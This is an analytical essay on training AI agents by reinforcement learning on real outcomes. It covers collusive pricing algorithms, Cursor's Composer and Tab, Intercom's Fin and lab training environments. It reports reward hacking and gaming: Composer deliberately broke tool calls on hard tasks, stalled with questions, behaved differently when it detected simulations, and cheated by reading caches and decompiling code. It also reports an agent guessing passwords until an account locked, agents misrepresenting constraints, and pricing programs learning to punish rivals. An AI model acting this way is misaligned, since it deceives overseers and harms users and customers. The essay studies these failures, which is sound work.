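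The programs consistently learned to charge high prices, typically somewhat below the monopoly level and far above the competitive level. The monopoly level is what a single owner of both firms would charge. At the competitive level, neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of this research, confirms that the programs' average profits were also above the competitive level, but rates the evidence for collusion only "weak positive".

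The programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. If one firm lowered its price, the other lowered its own, and both then gradually returned to the earlier prices. Suppose two shops each earn $100 a day at competitive prices and $150 a day when both charge high prices. A shop that undercuts the other earns $220 that day. If the rival responds with five days of low prices, the first shop gains $70 and then loses $50 a day for five days.

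The price cut is profitable only over a short horizon. With a discount factor of 0.95, the five days of losses that follow as punishment count for about $215, so the shop does better by keeping its price high. With a factor of 0.5, they count for only about $48, so the shop does better by undercutting. A program that maximizes only today's profit gives those losses no weight.

Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through the prices they set. They started with no knowledge of the market. With three or four firms, the collusion was weaker but still substantial.

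### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in real prices. German petrol stations have to report their prices publicly, and software said to learn from past prices and sales became widely available to them in 2017. The researchers could not see which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in four measures of behaviour: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, how it reacted to oil prices, and how it reacted to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017.

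Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, such as having a more ambitious manager. The researchers therefore used each brand's overall adoption rate to predict whether a station would adopt. When a brand is adopting widely, its headquarters may help a station with the cost, whatever the station's own manager is like.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary for competition lawyers by two of the researchers that shares the study's title, reports that adoption raised margins by about 15%. A margin is the gap between a station's prices and its costs, so a station that made 8 cents on a litre would make 1.2 cents more. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when every station adopted, compared with markets where none did. An earlier working paper by Assad found a rise of 9% overall and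 28% in two-station markets where both adopted, so the estimated effect depends on the version of the analysis.

According to the published study, margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if all the stations adopted the software. Weaker competition explains this pattern much better than improved demand prediction, which should also have helped stations with no competitor.

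Clark and Ershov add that where every station had adopted, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishment in the simulation. Part of this result comes from the method, because a faster response to rivals was one of the signs used to identify adopters. But the method would not explain why stations responded faster only to cuts.

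The study cannot show how the software produced the higher margins. The software's developers say little about how it works, and outsiders don't know whether a given pair of rivals used the same product. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one company, a2i Systems. If rivals share a supplier, its program might coordinate their prices without each station's copy learning to punish the other's price cuts.

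### Whether the simulations describe real markets

The most obvious problem with applying the simulation to real markets is that the programs learn slowly. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, although they began raising prices much earlier. At one price change a day, 300,000 rounds would take more than 800 years. An online shop could change prices every minute and finish in about seven months, but most other businesses can't change prices that often.

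*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is common in real pricing software, and cites work in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most of the research covers specific algorithms in specific market models.

Results with other algorithms are mixed. In a study cited by the 2021 review, programs that combined Q-learning with a neural network learned to collude faster than ordinary Q-learning programs. But when one of them faced an ordinary Q-learning program, it exploited that program. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) also reports that neural-network programs learned to keep prices high through rewards and punishments. The result seems to depend on the rival's algorithm, which a firm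 in a real market often doesn't know.

Researchers also disagree about whether the high prices are collusion. A program that stops experimenting too early may never learn that a lower price would earn more. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that under some conditions Q-learning firms get stuck at high prices once they stop experimenting, and calculates a minimum probability of this. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes other programs that reach high prices even though they store too little history to punish competitors.

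Customers pay the same high price whether it results from a mistake or from punishment, but the cause affects how long the price will last. A firm with a better program can undercut rivals that price high by mistake and take their customers, but if those rivals punish price cuts, the better program will learn to keep its price high as well. Calvano and colleagues argue that their programs had learned real collusion, because the programs were close to making the best possible response to each other.

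These programs raise profits at the customers' expense, so Barak and Edelman's expectation that firms will fix AI systems that hurt their profits doesn't apply. The law may not give firms a reason to fix the programs either. Clark and Ershov explain that competition law in most countries targets agreements between firms, and two programs that separately learn to keep prices high have not made an agreement. They suggest that regulators test pricing software in simulated markets before firms use it, for example by cutting a rival's price and watching how the program responds.

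Such a test is practical because a pricing program can take so few actions. With 15 possible prices and a memory of one round, the table for two firms has only 3,375 entries, and a regulator could examine how the program responds to every possible price cut. The program can't advertise, write to a supplier or tamper with the accounts, so it is very far from world optimisation. It still learned to punish a competitor when its developers rewarded only profit. An agent with an email account and the same reward could also propose a deal to its rival, as language models have done in business simulations when prompted to make money.

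## Coding and customer-service agents trained on user behaviour

A coding agent can edit files, run commands and search the web, whereas a pricing program can only choose a number from a list. Cursor, which sells a code editor with AI built in, has been training a coding agent on how working programmers respond to it. Cursor has given the clearest public account of online RL on an agent with a wide range of actions, including two ways the agent learned to cheat. Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin, can do less, but Intercom's income from it depends more directly on results, because Intercom charges for each conversation it counts as resolved.

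### Teaching Tab when to suggest nothing

Cursor first used online RL on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains the method. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a very large record of which suggestions people accept. Wrong suggestions interrupt people's work, and sometimes the next edit is impossible to predict. Cursor trained Tab itself not to make suggestions that people would probably reject, rather than adding a second model to hide them.

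In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion is worth on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab should show a suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted, because its expected reward is 0.15, but not one with a 10% chance, because its expected reward is −0.15. Cursor can change the threshold by changing the scores for accepted and rejected suggestions. The reward it actually uses also depends on the size of the suggestion. Without some such adjustment, Tab could score well by suggesting little more than closing brackets.

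The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply only about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all of the improvement was in fewer interruptions. For example, programmers who used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions and reject 70 would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49.

### Real programmers instead of simulated ones

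When a user asks Composer, Cursor's coding agent, to fix a bug or add a feature, it reads the code, makes changes and runs commands. Developers usually train such agents in simulated environments that contain a copy of some code, a task and a way to check the result. This works very well because a computer is easy to copy, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues pointed out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026. The programmer who directs the agent is much harder to simulate.

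Real requests are often short and vague. In CursorBench, a set of test tasks Cursor took from its own engineers' sessions, half of the task descriptions have 390 characters or fewer. Typical descriptions in the public benchmarks Cursor compared it with are three to eight times as long. A real programmer may also know things that aren't in the code, or dislike a working solution because it is hard to read. An AI developer can have another model play the programmer, but the agent then learns that model's mistakes about how people behave, just as a sales agent would if its simulated customers never lost interest.

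Another weakness of simulations is that a model may detect them. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, reports that the model sometimes does, and that it then tries tricks to raise its reward and behaves differently than it does in production. Training on live use narrows this gap because the rewards come from the setting where people use the model.

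### A new version every five hours

Cursor's training cycle for Composer has five steps:

1. The editor records how programmers respond to the current version, across billions of tokens of use.
2. Cursor's software turns those responses into rewards.
3. The training program works out how to adjust all the model's weights, and updates them.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, to check that it has not become noticeably worse at anything.
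5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. This lets it train on fresh data and avoid most of the mismatch between old and new policies that YouTube had to correct for. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would also make it easier to reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy and each update needs a large batch.

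Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on live users.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

Cursor published these changes without baselines or margins of error. If, for example, 10% of Composer's responses used to draw a dissatisfied follow-up and the 3.13% is a relative change, the rate would fall to about 9.7%. Under the sample-size rule used earlier for the shop, detecting that drop would take about 147,000 responses from each version, which is practical for a company with Cursor's traffic but not for a small one. The three results may also be connected, since people who wait less may complain less even if the code is no better.

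Cursor's measures depend more on what people do with the code afterwards than the thumbs-up data that OpenAI used for GPT-4o did. This behaviour is a better sign of whether the code was useful, although it still comes soon after the edit.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to take actions such as reading a file or running a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so let it avoid a negative reward.

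Suppose a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt is worth, on average,

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

A discarded attempt is worth 0, so a broken call is the better choice here and on any other task with less than a 50% chance of success. The example leaves out the baseline that training programs often subtract. Discarded attempts never change the weights, but training on the failures makes ordinary attempts at hard tasks less likely, which makes broken calls more likely.

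Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also scores −1, a real attempt with a 30% chance of success scores 0.6 higher on average than a broken call, and trying is better whenever success is possible.

Tab can also get a reward of zero, by showing no suggestion, but Cursor designed that reward deliberately. Users haven't asked Tab for a suggestion, so it should show nothing when it is unsure. However, someone who asks Composer to fix a bug would usually prefer an attempt that might work to a broken command.

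Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it did not write. This hack is harder to remove, because a question is often the right response to a vague request and Cursor wanted Composer to ask some. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, however many questions Composer asked. Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of editing, which would otherwise have fallen steeply.

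### Whether real users catch cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, since any step between a user's behaviour and the reward may contain a mistake that the model can exploit. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with in live training. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, with nothing else to check it against. Real users need working code and complain when they don't get it, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

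Cursor's two examples support this only in part. A programmer who got a broken tool call was presumably annoyed, but Cursor's software discarded the example before the annoyance could affect the reward. Cursor's staff noticed the problem with clarifying questions by watching how often Composer edited code. In both cases the reward was wrong even though the users were real. Live use gave Cursor a chance to notice quickly and correct the reward by hand.

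The larger difficulty is that people accept work they have not checked. A programmer in a hurry may keep code after a glance, and a security hole in it may go unnoticed for months. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model. That is true by definition, but a reward based on whether users keep the code may not meet that condition.

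Suppose one version of Composer writes code that works 70% of the time and otherwise fails with a visible error. Programmers keep 70% of its edits. Another version writes code that works only 60% of the time, but the other 40% appears to work, and programmers notice half of those hidden failures before Cursor calculates the reward. They keep 80% of its edits, so a reward for edits that stay in the codebase favours the worse version. The better version would earn the higher reward only if programmers noticed more than three-quarters of the hidden failures in time.

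Nobody has shown that Composer learned to do this, and the experimental evidence from elsewhere is disputed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* claims that training on human approval teaches models to mislead the people who judge them. A critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), finds the risk plausible, especially for future models, but concludes that problems in the experimental set-up probably inflated the reported effects a good deal.

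There is better evidence that people can reward something that does not help them. WSN (2026), New York University's student newspaper, describes an experiment in which 240 participants consistently rated slower chatbot replies as more useful and intelligent than otherwise identical faster ones. A model trained on such ratings could learn to take longer than necessary, though Composer evidently did not, since it became faster.

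Cursor's argument is therefore strongest for faults that a programmer runs into almost at once, such as a program that crashes or a change to the wrong file. It is weak for faults that appear after the reward is assigned, and it would become weaker if programmers checked less as agents improved.

### Longer jobs and later versions of Composer

Most of Composer's jobs are still short, and it gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects agents to work for longer in the background, with users checking in every few hours or less often. Feedback would become rarer, but each piece would be more informative because the user would be judging a finished job. Cursor is adapting its training to this change.

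The change would lengthen the horizon because the jobs take longer, not because of the later penalties in Christiano's argument. A few hours is far below Rohin Shah's limit, but it would still cause problems for Cursor's method. A programmer who used to react ten times a day might react twice, leaving a fifth as many rewards to learn from. A six-hour job would also outlast the five-hour cycle, so the feedback would arrive after Cursor had replaced the version that started the work.

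Cursor has considered outcomes that take even longer to observe. In a discussion summarised by ZenML, the company's team talked about possible signals including whether accepted code stays in place, whether the user switches to another model, and whether the user stops using Cursor. Users may take weeks or months to leave a product, so a reward based on departures would be similar to the return visits that recommendation systems try to predict. The team was discussing ideas, not describing Cursor's practice. It also discussed how feedback from thumbs-up buttons over-represents the kind of user who presses them.

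Cursor has continued to rely heavily on simulation for later versions. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on code and then by RL on a large set of tasks, in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions as closely as possible. The main reward depends on whether the code is correct, concise and well engineered. Cursor added smaller rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It also watched for new habits during training, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and sometimes added a reward to correct them.

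Another penalty discourages wasted effort. If x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns that the model uses, the penalty is

((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where k and q set the shape of the curve. With k at 1 and q at 0.5, the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points, but 3 more units after the first 99 cost only about 0.3. The model therefore has a strong reason to be quick on an easy task and little reason to rush a long one.

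On long tasks, Composer 2 summarises its own progress so that it can continue after its context window fills up. The final reward applies to everything it writes during the task, including the summaries.

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. For some of them, it deleted a feature from a codebase with thorough tests and had the model rebuild it. The model found ways to cheat on these tasks too, such as extracting information from a Python cache and decompiling Java bytecode. A developer can train a model in simulation first and then update it on live use, but most of the training Cursor describes for these versions consists of exercises that can be checked quickly.

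### What Intercom counts as a resolved conversation

Fin answers customers' questions for other companies by chat, email and phone, and can carry out jobs such as refunds. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution and $9.99 when Fin finds a sales prospect who meets the client's criteria and passes them on, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. Clients who run Fin on another company's help-desk software pay $49 a month for the basic plan, which covers the first 50 resolutions, and $0.99 for each additional one.

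Intercom counts two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer indicates that the answer helped, for example by writing "Ok thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer gets an answer and leaves without asking for more help. The client pays the same for both and, according to Sher, pays even when a frustrated customer gives up. The client does not pay if Fin detects the frustration and hands over to a person, or if the customer asks for one. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge. If the customer gives up and telephones the company instead, the conversation would presumably still count as resolved.

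There is also no charge when Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies. Composer learned to ask too many questions because they carried no risk. Training Fin directly on its billing would create the opposite incentive, to ask too few. As an example with invented figures, suppose a customer sends a vague request, and Fin can either guess at an answer or ask what the customer means.

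| Result | Fin guesses | Fin asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Customer gets the help they need | 40% | 56% |
| Customer gets a poor answer and leaves | 35% | 8% |
| Customer asks for a person | 25% | 16% |
| Customer leaves without an answer | 0% | 20% |
| Average charge | $0.74 | $0.63 |

Asking first helps more people, but guessing earns 11 cents more per conversation.

### How Intercom trains Fin

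Fin consists of several models. Some find and rank relevant help articles, others decide when to involve a person, and one writes the answer. Fergal Reid, who leads AI at Intercom, said on the podcast Chain of Thought in February 2026 that the company uses direct feedback from users to train the model that finds articles, so that it learns which articles tend to solve which problems.

Intercom trains language models by RL, with a reward based partly on a "resolution model" that predicts whether an answer has solved the customer's problem. The reward also covers the answer's length and use of bullet points, and other language models act as judges. The training runs offline on stored data, and Intercom then tests the finished model on live customers. Reid said that Intercom did not run RL directly on live use, although it might eventually. He thought that few companies did, and that constant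 updating was less valuable because customer service changes month to month rather than day to day.

The reward for some of Fin's models therefore included a measure closely related to what Intercom bills for. Whether it rewarded the same thing depends on what the resolution model had learned to predict. A model that predicts confirmed resolutions will give a low score to an answer that only drives people away, while one that predicts everything Intercom bills for may give that answer a high score. Reid described the resolution model as a stand-in for the signal that users give, which is consistent with either possibility.

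When Reid gave the interview, Fin's main answers still came from Anthropic's Claude. A month later, Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* announced that Intercom's own model, Apex 1.0, was handling nearly all chats and emails in English. VentureBeat reported that Intercom had trained Apex using RL "grounded in real resolution outcomes", but did not explain how the reward worked. This suggests that resolutions shaped Apex's training, but the public evidence does not establish that the reward was the outcome Intercom bills for.

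Intercom checks for the most obvious abuse. It requires a new model to increase the number of customers who leave silently after an answer without reducing the number who confirm that it helped, and it expects the ratio between the two to stay roughly constant. Reid said the aim was to avoid building "a deflection machine", meaning a system that gets rid of people. He put confirmed resolutions at about 30–40% of silent ones, so in most of the conversations that Intercom bills as resolved, the customer has not confirmed that the answer helped. Intercom also advertises its newest model by its confirmed resolutions, the stricter measure. Fin reports 8.6% more of these for Apex 2.0 than for Apex 1.0, and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (statements the model has made up).

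Training only on confirmed resolutions can still lead a model to avoid hard cases, as Composer did with its broken calls. In 2025 Intercom used imitation, not RL, to train versions of a small model that summarises the customer's problem before Fin looks for an answer. Fin answered 36% of the test conversations with the version that learned only from confirmed resolutions, and 63% with a version that learned from a wider set. The first version had learned from easy cases, and it wrote a summary only when the problem was extremely clear.

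### The extra resolutions that came from waiting

An experiment at Intercom shows how a bill can rise even when the answers don't improve. *Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025) reports that the company delayed Fin's replies by 5 to 20 seconds in a small share of conversations, and the resolution rate rose by up to 2 percentage points. Most of the increase came from people who left without saying anything, as Intercom had expected. But confirmed resolutions also rose, by about 0.4 points with the longer delays, and negative feedback did not increase. Tabacof's best explanation is that people value a reply more when it seems to have taken effort, which agrees with the New York University experiment.

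Intercom's check on the ratio of confirmed to silent resolutions would probably have missed this. Suppose Fin resolves 60% of conversations, and confirmed resolutions are 35% as common as silent ones. Adding 0.4 points to the confirmed resolutions and 1.6 points to the silent ones would lower the ratio only from 35% to 34.7%. A model that had learned to write longer answers, which took longer to appear, could have passed the check. Intercom now corrects for delay when it compares versions.

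Intercom could have made money by slowing Fin down. At the two million conversations a week that VentureBeat reported in March 2026, raising the resolution rate by 2 percentage points would bring in about $40,000 a week, or $2 million a year. Intercom made Fin faster instead. Tabacof says this is because the clients who pay for resolutions would much prefer a good experience for their customers to a marginally higher resolution rate. This is the kind of self-correction that Barak and Edelman expect. It helped that Intercom ran the experiment and understood what had caused the increase.

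### What outcome pricing gives a company reason to do

Under outcome-based pricing, a client pays only when the AI delivers an agreed result. Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution, so with two million conversations a week, each extra percentage point in its resolution rate is worth about $1 million a year. Under a fixed monthly fee, a better rate would help Intercom keep and attract clients but would not change the current month's bill. Billing per resolution also requires Intercom to record whether each conversation was resolved, so it gets millions of training labels at almost no extra cost.

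A higher resolution rate also lowers the cost of each resolution sold. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Intercom chose the $0.99 price although it expected each resolution to cost $1.21. Fin resolved 23% of conversations at launch. If every conversation costs the same whether or not Fin resolves it, those figures imply a cost of about 28 cents per conversation. At the average rate of 67% that VentureBeat reported in March, that comes to 42 cents per resolution, so Intercom would make a profit at $0.99 even if computing got no cheaper.

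These are good reasons to train on the billed outcome, but they don't show that any particular company does so. A company can raise its resolution rate by improving its help articles, writing better instructions or buying a stronger model. Reid attributed most of Fin's improvement up to February 2026 to the systems around the main language model. A company may also train on a stricter measure than the one it bills by, because clients may leave if they find they have paid for conversations that frustrated their customers.

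How well clients can detect this depends on who counts the resolutions. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a guide for buyers, warns of an "inherent conflict of interest" when a vendor charges per resolved conversation and its own AI judges which conversations count. It advises buyers to read transcripts and to ask how many resolved customers come back within a day or two. Intercom, which makes Fin, is partly describing its competitors, but its own assumed resolutions raise the same question. The client pays for them but may never hear from the customers whose problems weren't solved.

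Outcome pricing is spreading. Rike and Buchanan cite a 2026 survey in which 23% of companies building AI products used it, up from 18% six months earlier. *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (Tutova, 2026) reports that Zendesk, another customer-service company, is also counting on it. *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* (The Information) reports that OpenAI has begun to offer some large customers the same arrangement for tasks such as support conversations. This gives a developer of general models the same reason Intercom has to train on billed results, potentially across many more kinds of work. But charging for outcomes does not require training on them, and OpenAI could offer this pricing with a model it had trained entirely on short exercises.

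## What leading labs train their agents on

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they train agents than Cursor does. Most public information comes from their suppliers, people in the industry, and smaller companies that use similar methods. These sources mainly describe RL environments, which are simulated workplaces where an agent practises the same task many times. An environment contains a copy of software that the developer can reset, and tools that let the agent take actions such as clicking, typing or running code. Each task adds a written request and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores the attempt.

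Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at start-ups and AI labs for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Their examples of training environments include a copy of Airbnb, where the agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and a copy of Excel, where it has to build a table of revenue by region. The grader compares the table with a reference solution.

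### One expense claim, from prompt to reward

*From RL to IRL* (Mishra, 2026), a talk by a researcher at Amazon's AGI Lab, describes an agent learning to file an expense claim. The agent gets a prompt to enter an amount in a form and submit it. It sees a screenshot and a description of the page's structure, takes an action such as typing in a box, and gets a new screenshot. When it finishes, a grader can check the simulated company's database for a claim with the right amount.

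The training program runs many attempts at the same task and compares their scores, as in the four-shop example. Suppose 2 of 64 attempts file the claim and score 1, while the other 62 score 0. The average is about 0.03, so each success counts as +0.97 and each failure as −0.03. If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore want tasks that the current model solves at least 2–3% of the time. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

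Long tasks are hard to train on because an agent may rarely complete one. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It will finish a 10-step task in about 60% of attempts, but a 100-step task in only about 0.6%. A batch of 64 attempts at the longer task has about a 32% chance of containing at least one success. Developers can start with shorter tasks, give credit for partial progress, or teach the agent to recover from mistakes.

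Mishra shows two early attempts that failed. In one, the agent entered the right amount, but its session had expired and it had to sign in again. It guessed passwords until the site locked the account. In the other, it clicked a "Submit" button inside an advertisement and began filling in personal details on another website. A check of the database would mark both attempts as failures. But the same check would pass Mishra's example of an unacceptable success, in which the agent files the claim and also sends the chief executive an unwanted resignation letter.

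Mishra therefore recommends penalising dangerous actions along the way. He also recommends leaving expired sessions and slow pages in the exercise, so that the agent learns to wait, go back or ask for help. In a later attempt, the agent ignored the advertisement, handed control to a simulated user at the sign-in page, and then finished the claim. This single illustrative run does not measure how reliable the agent had become.

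### From tests to written criteria

Labs began with mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. The same approach works for some office questions. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CRMWeaver*, describe a small research model from Alibaba that searches a simulated copy of Salesforce, a system for keeping customer records. One question asks which states closed customers' cases fastest in a certain quarter. The reward is

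R = 0.1 × format + 0.9 × answer

The format score depends on whether the response has the required structure. For questions about data, the answer score is 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. A well-formatted response earns a total of 0.1 if the answer is wrong and 1 if it is right. The model first learned to imitate successful attempts by GPT-4.1 and was then trained with RL. On a separate set of business tasks, its average score rose from 19.9 to 55.6, with help from a memory of earlier solutions. Without the RL stage it reached 49.2, so imitation produced most of the improvement.

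Exact matching is too crude for much other work, including some programming. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests, but some are better designed than others. According to *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark.

Labs increasingly use rubrics, which are written criteria that a language model can use to grade each attempt. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that labs hire finance professionals, doctors and lawyers to design tasks, write model solutions and specify what earns a reward. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing rubrics to designing the bar exam. Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's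 *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

For example, a rubric for a letter refusing a refund might have five equally weighted criteria: the letter cites the right policy, states the right amount, explains how to appeal, stays polite and avoids promises the company can't keep. A letter that meets four of them would score 0.8. Partial credit is useful on long tasks, where complete success is rare. But if no criterion covers whether the customer was owed the refund, a letter that wrongly refuses it could get full marks.

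Some companies combine rubrics with checks on the software itself. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam et al., 2026) describes a simulated customer-support desk built by Uber AI Solutions, where an agent can look up orders, issue refunds and lock accounts it suspects of fraud. When only the final result earned a reward, agents misrepresented constraints in about 40% of the episodes that training reinforced, and made things up in about 3.8%. The fuller reward also checks for records the agent should not have created, compares the agent's claims with the data it looked up, and deducts points for repeated or unnecessary steps. Other models grade the agent's reasoning against rubrics. The paper does not report how much training on this reward improves an agent's behavior.

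Checks like these examine the agent's method but, unlike the process feedback in MONA, they usually add to a reward for the result.

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. For instance, a coding model may search for a published solution or read a later version of the code that contains the fix. Models had become less likely to cheat over the previous year, but reward hacking was still a top concern.

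A grader's mistakes do more damage on hard tasks. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 attempts cheat and fool the grader. These make up about 4% of rewarded attempts if the model solves the task 500 times, but 40% if it solves it only 30 times. As labs move to longer tasks with lower success rates, they need better graders just to keep this share from rising.

### Who builds the environments, and what they cost

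In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling RL environments. Nearly all had fewer than 20 employees and no more than three main customers. Older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge also sell environments, and the labs have their own teams. Google owns Docs, Sheets and Maps, so it doesn't need to copy them.

Barber and Denain collected most of these prices, some of them from other published estimates.

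| Item | Typical reported cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing power used to train on one task | About $2,400 |
| Contract with a supplier, per quarter | Often six or seven figures |

Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, and training on them would cost another $1.2 billion in computing power.

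Suppliers' sales suggest that spending has risen quickly. The Information reports that Fleet, a start-up that sells environments, went from $1 million in annualised revenue in late 2025 to more than $60 million in 2026. Fleet annualises by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so the 2026 figure means it earned more than $15 million in one quarter. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the training company micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data for building environments.

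Other spending figures combine environments with other kinds of training data. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, so few of them can be working a full day at a lawyer's rate. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* reports that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, but gives no separate figure for environments.

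Outsiders still cannot see which tasks a leading lab uses, how much each contributes to a model's training, or how the lab weights its rewards. Environment suppliers often don't know either. An environment can produce good examples for a model to imitate as well as rewards for RL, and one founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers used environments for each.

### Which jobs, and for how long

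Demand is growing for environments that cover office work, such as filing reports, editing spreadsheets and updating customer records. According to Stanciuc, the start-up Plato pays professionals to recreate their own jobs in customer support, finance, accounting, human resources and healthcare administration.

No public list shows which occupations the labs' private environments cover, but benchmarks roughly indicate where computer-based tasks are available. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examines 29 benchmarks and counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more test prompts. By this measure, the benchmarks cover 208 of 923 US occupations.

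| Job family | Occupations covered |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 |
| Sales | 6 of 22 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

Coverage of individual tasks is much lower, at 924 of 18,797, or about 5%. Mercor sells training data, so it has an interest in showing gaps. A lab may also have private environments for jobs that no public benchmark covers.

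Environments can also make a job easier than it really is. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a simulated calendar in which agents schedule meetings. The agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the request gave each calendar's exact identifier, but about 40% of the time when it described the calendars in ordinary language, as a colleague would.

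Tasks are getting longer. Kourabi and Patel describe OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which has over 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. Many of these tasks would take a person several hours. In August 2026, Halluminate, a company that builds environments for financial work, published a benchmark of 88 problems in which an agent does the checks that precede the purchase of a company. Some attempts take hundreds of steps. These figures measure the amount of work, not the delay before a reward, because a model may finish several hours of human work in minutes.

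A few start-ups offer longer delays. E.env builds trading exercises from real market data, whose consequences unfold over up to 96 hours. TrustList's *Reific* (2026) describes environments in which data from sources such as a wind farm or a factory arrives while the agent works, and the grader scores the agent against what happened instead of an expert's answer. *Reific* reports that training an open model on these environments raised the share of new tasks it fully solved from 25.6% to 39.5%. Neither company offers evidence that a leading lab trains on its environments.

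These products bring real outcomes into training without putting an agent in charge of a real business. When an environment uses old records, the developer can replay four days in minutes, but the records contain only what happened after the decisions people actually made. If the agent shuts down a turbine that kept running in the records, the developer has to model the consequences.

### Longer tasks that still end

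There are good reasons to see this as movement towards world optimisation. Developers can combine copies of Slack, a browser and a code editor into one environment, and have a simulated colleague change the request halfway through. Labs also want to sell more than separate tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028. According to Stanciuc, Plato plans to spend some of its new money on sending agents to gather experience on real tasks.

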